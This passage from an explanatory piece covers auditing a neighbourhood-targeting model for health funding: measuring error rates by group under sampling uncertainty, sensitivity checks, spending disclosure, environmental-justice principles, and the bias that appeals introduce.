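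The places the model selects need to be compared with those that receive help now and those that a simple rule based on census income would choose. A complicated model that improves on neither is not worth its risks. The model also has to be tested in places it was not trained on, at distances from its training areas similar to those in its intended use.

The auditor should report sensitivity, precision, the false-alarm rate and calibration separately by income, by race, and for urban and rural areas. Calculating all four requires knowing the true need, so the audit requires a measure of need that did not go into the model, such as the kind of health survey that Cincinnati lacked.

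Sensitivity is the hardest to measure, because the auditor has to look for need in places the tool did not select. In the 400-area example, the tool did not select 192 higher-status areas, 14 of which had high need. If the auditor surveys 40 of the 192, on average about 3 will have high need, which implies that the tool missed 3/40 × 192, or about 14. But by chance the auditor could easily find 1 or 5, which would change the estimate to about 5 or 24.

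| High-need areas found in the 40 | Implied number missed | Estimated sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 56 |
| 3 | 14 | 29 |
| 5 | 24 | 20 |

An honest auditor would publish that range. To narrow it, the auditor could survey more areas, or concentrate on those just below the cut-off and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Surveying only the selected areas would cost less, but it would measure only precision and could not detect areas in need that the map left out.

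The audit should also test the effect of plausible mistakes. Replacing last year's photographs with this year's, or shifting the cut-off slightly, shows how many areas would gain or lose help for no good reason. If a tenth of the list changes, the agency might assign the last places by lottery, since the tool can't tell those areas apart.

Someone then has to check how the money was spent. According to CMS, ACOs that receive advance payments must publish how much they received and how they spent it, under headings such as staff and care for underserved patients. This makes waste easier to spot, but finding out whether the money did any good requires measuring patients' health.

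### What residents can contribute

Environmental justice is a movement concerned with pollution and other hazards in poor and minority communities, and its researchers have long argued about maps. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023) applies three of the movement's principles to auditing algorithms. The first is that risks should be fairly distributed, and it is the only one an audit of error rates covers. The other two are that decision-makers should recognise the different experiences of the people affected, and that those people should be able to take part in the decision.

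*EJAI* (2026) reviews work on the screening tools that communities use to contest polluting projects. These tools often give more weight to abstract scores than to local knowledge, and practitioners trust them less when the underlying data are old or undisclosed. The researchers it cites recommend showing where each figure comes from and connecting the data to action.

Residents know things that photographs don't show, such as that a clinic on the map closed in March, that a sidewalk floods whenever it rains, or that a well-kept block is full of families sharing apartments. *Visualizing Environmental Justice Issues in Urban Areas with a Community-based Approach* (2021) designed its measure of how close people live to sources of pollution for one underrepresented Chicago community, instead of starting from a national index. Such a measure may fit poorly elsewhere, but it is more likely to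 include the hazards that this community worries about.

Residents also have a claim to help choose the aim. A modeller has no special authority to decide whether preventing a complication in Millside should count twice as much as preventing one in Hillview, because that is not a technical question.

Participation has its own bias, because people with time, confidence and fluent English are more likely to take part. Suppose the state lets areas appeal if the tool misses them, and has extra places for those that succeed. Half of the 14 missed higher-status areas appeal, but only 2 of the 20 missed lower-status ones do. If every appeal succeeds, sensitivity rises from 30 to 65 percent in the higher-status group and from 75 to 77.5 percent in the lower-status one. Seven of the nine additional needy areas that get help are in the higher-status group.

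The state could offset this by randomly choosing areas that the tool did not select and no one appealed for, and sending staff to ask people there what they need. These visits would also provide evidence on missed areas, which is the hardest evidence to collect for the audit.
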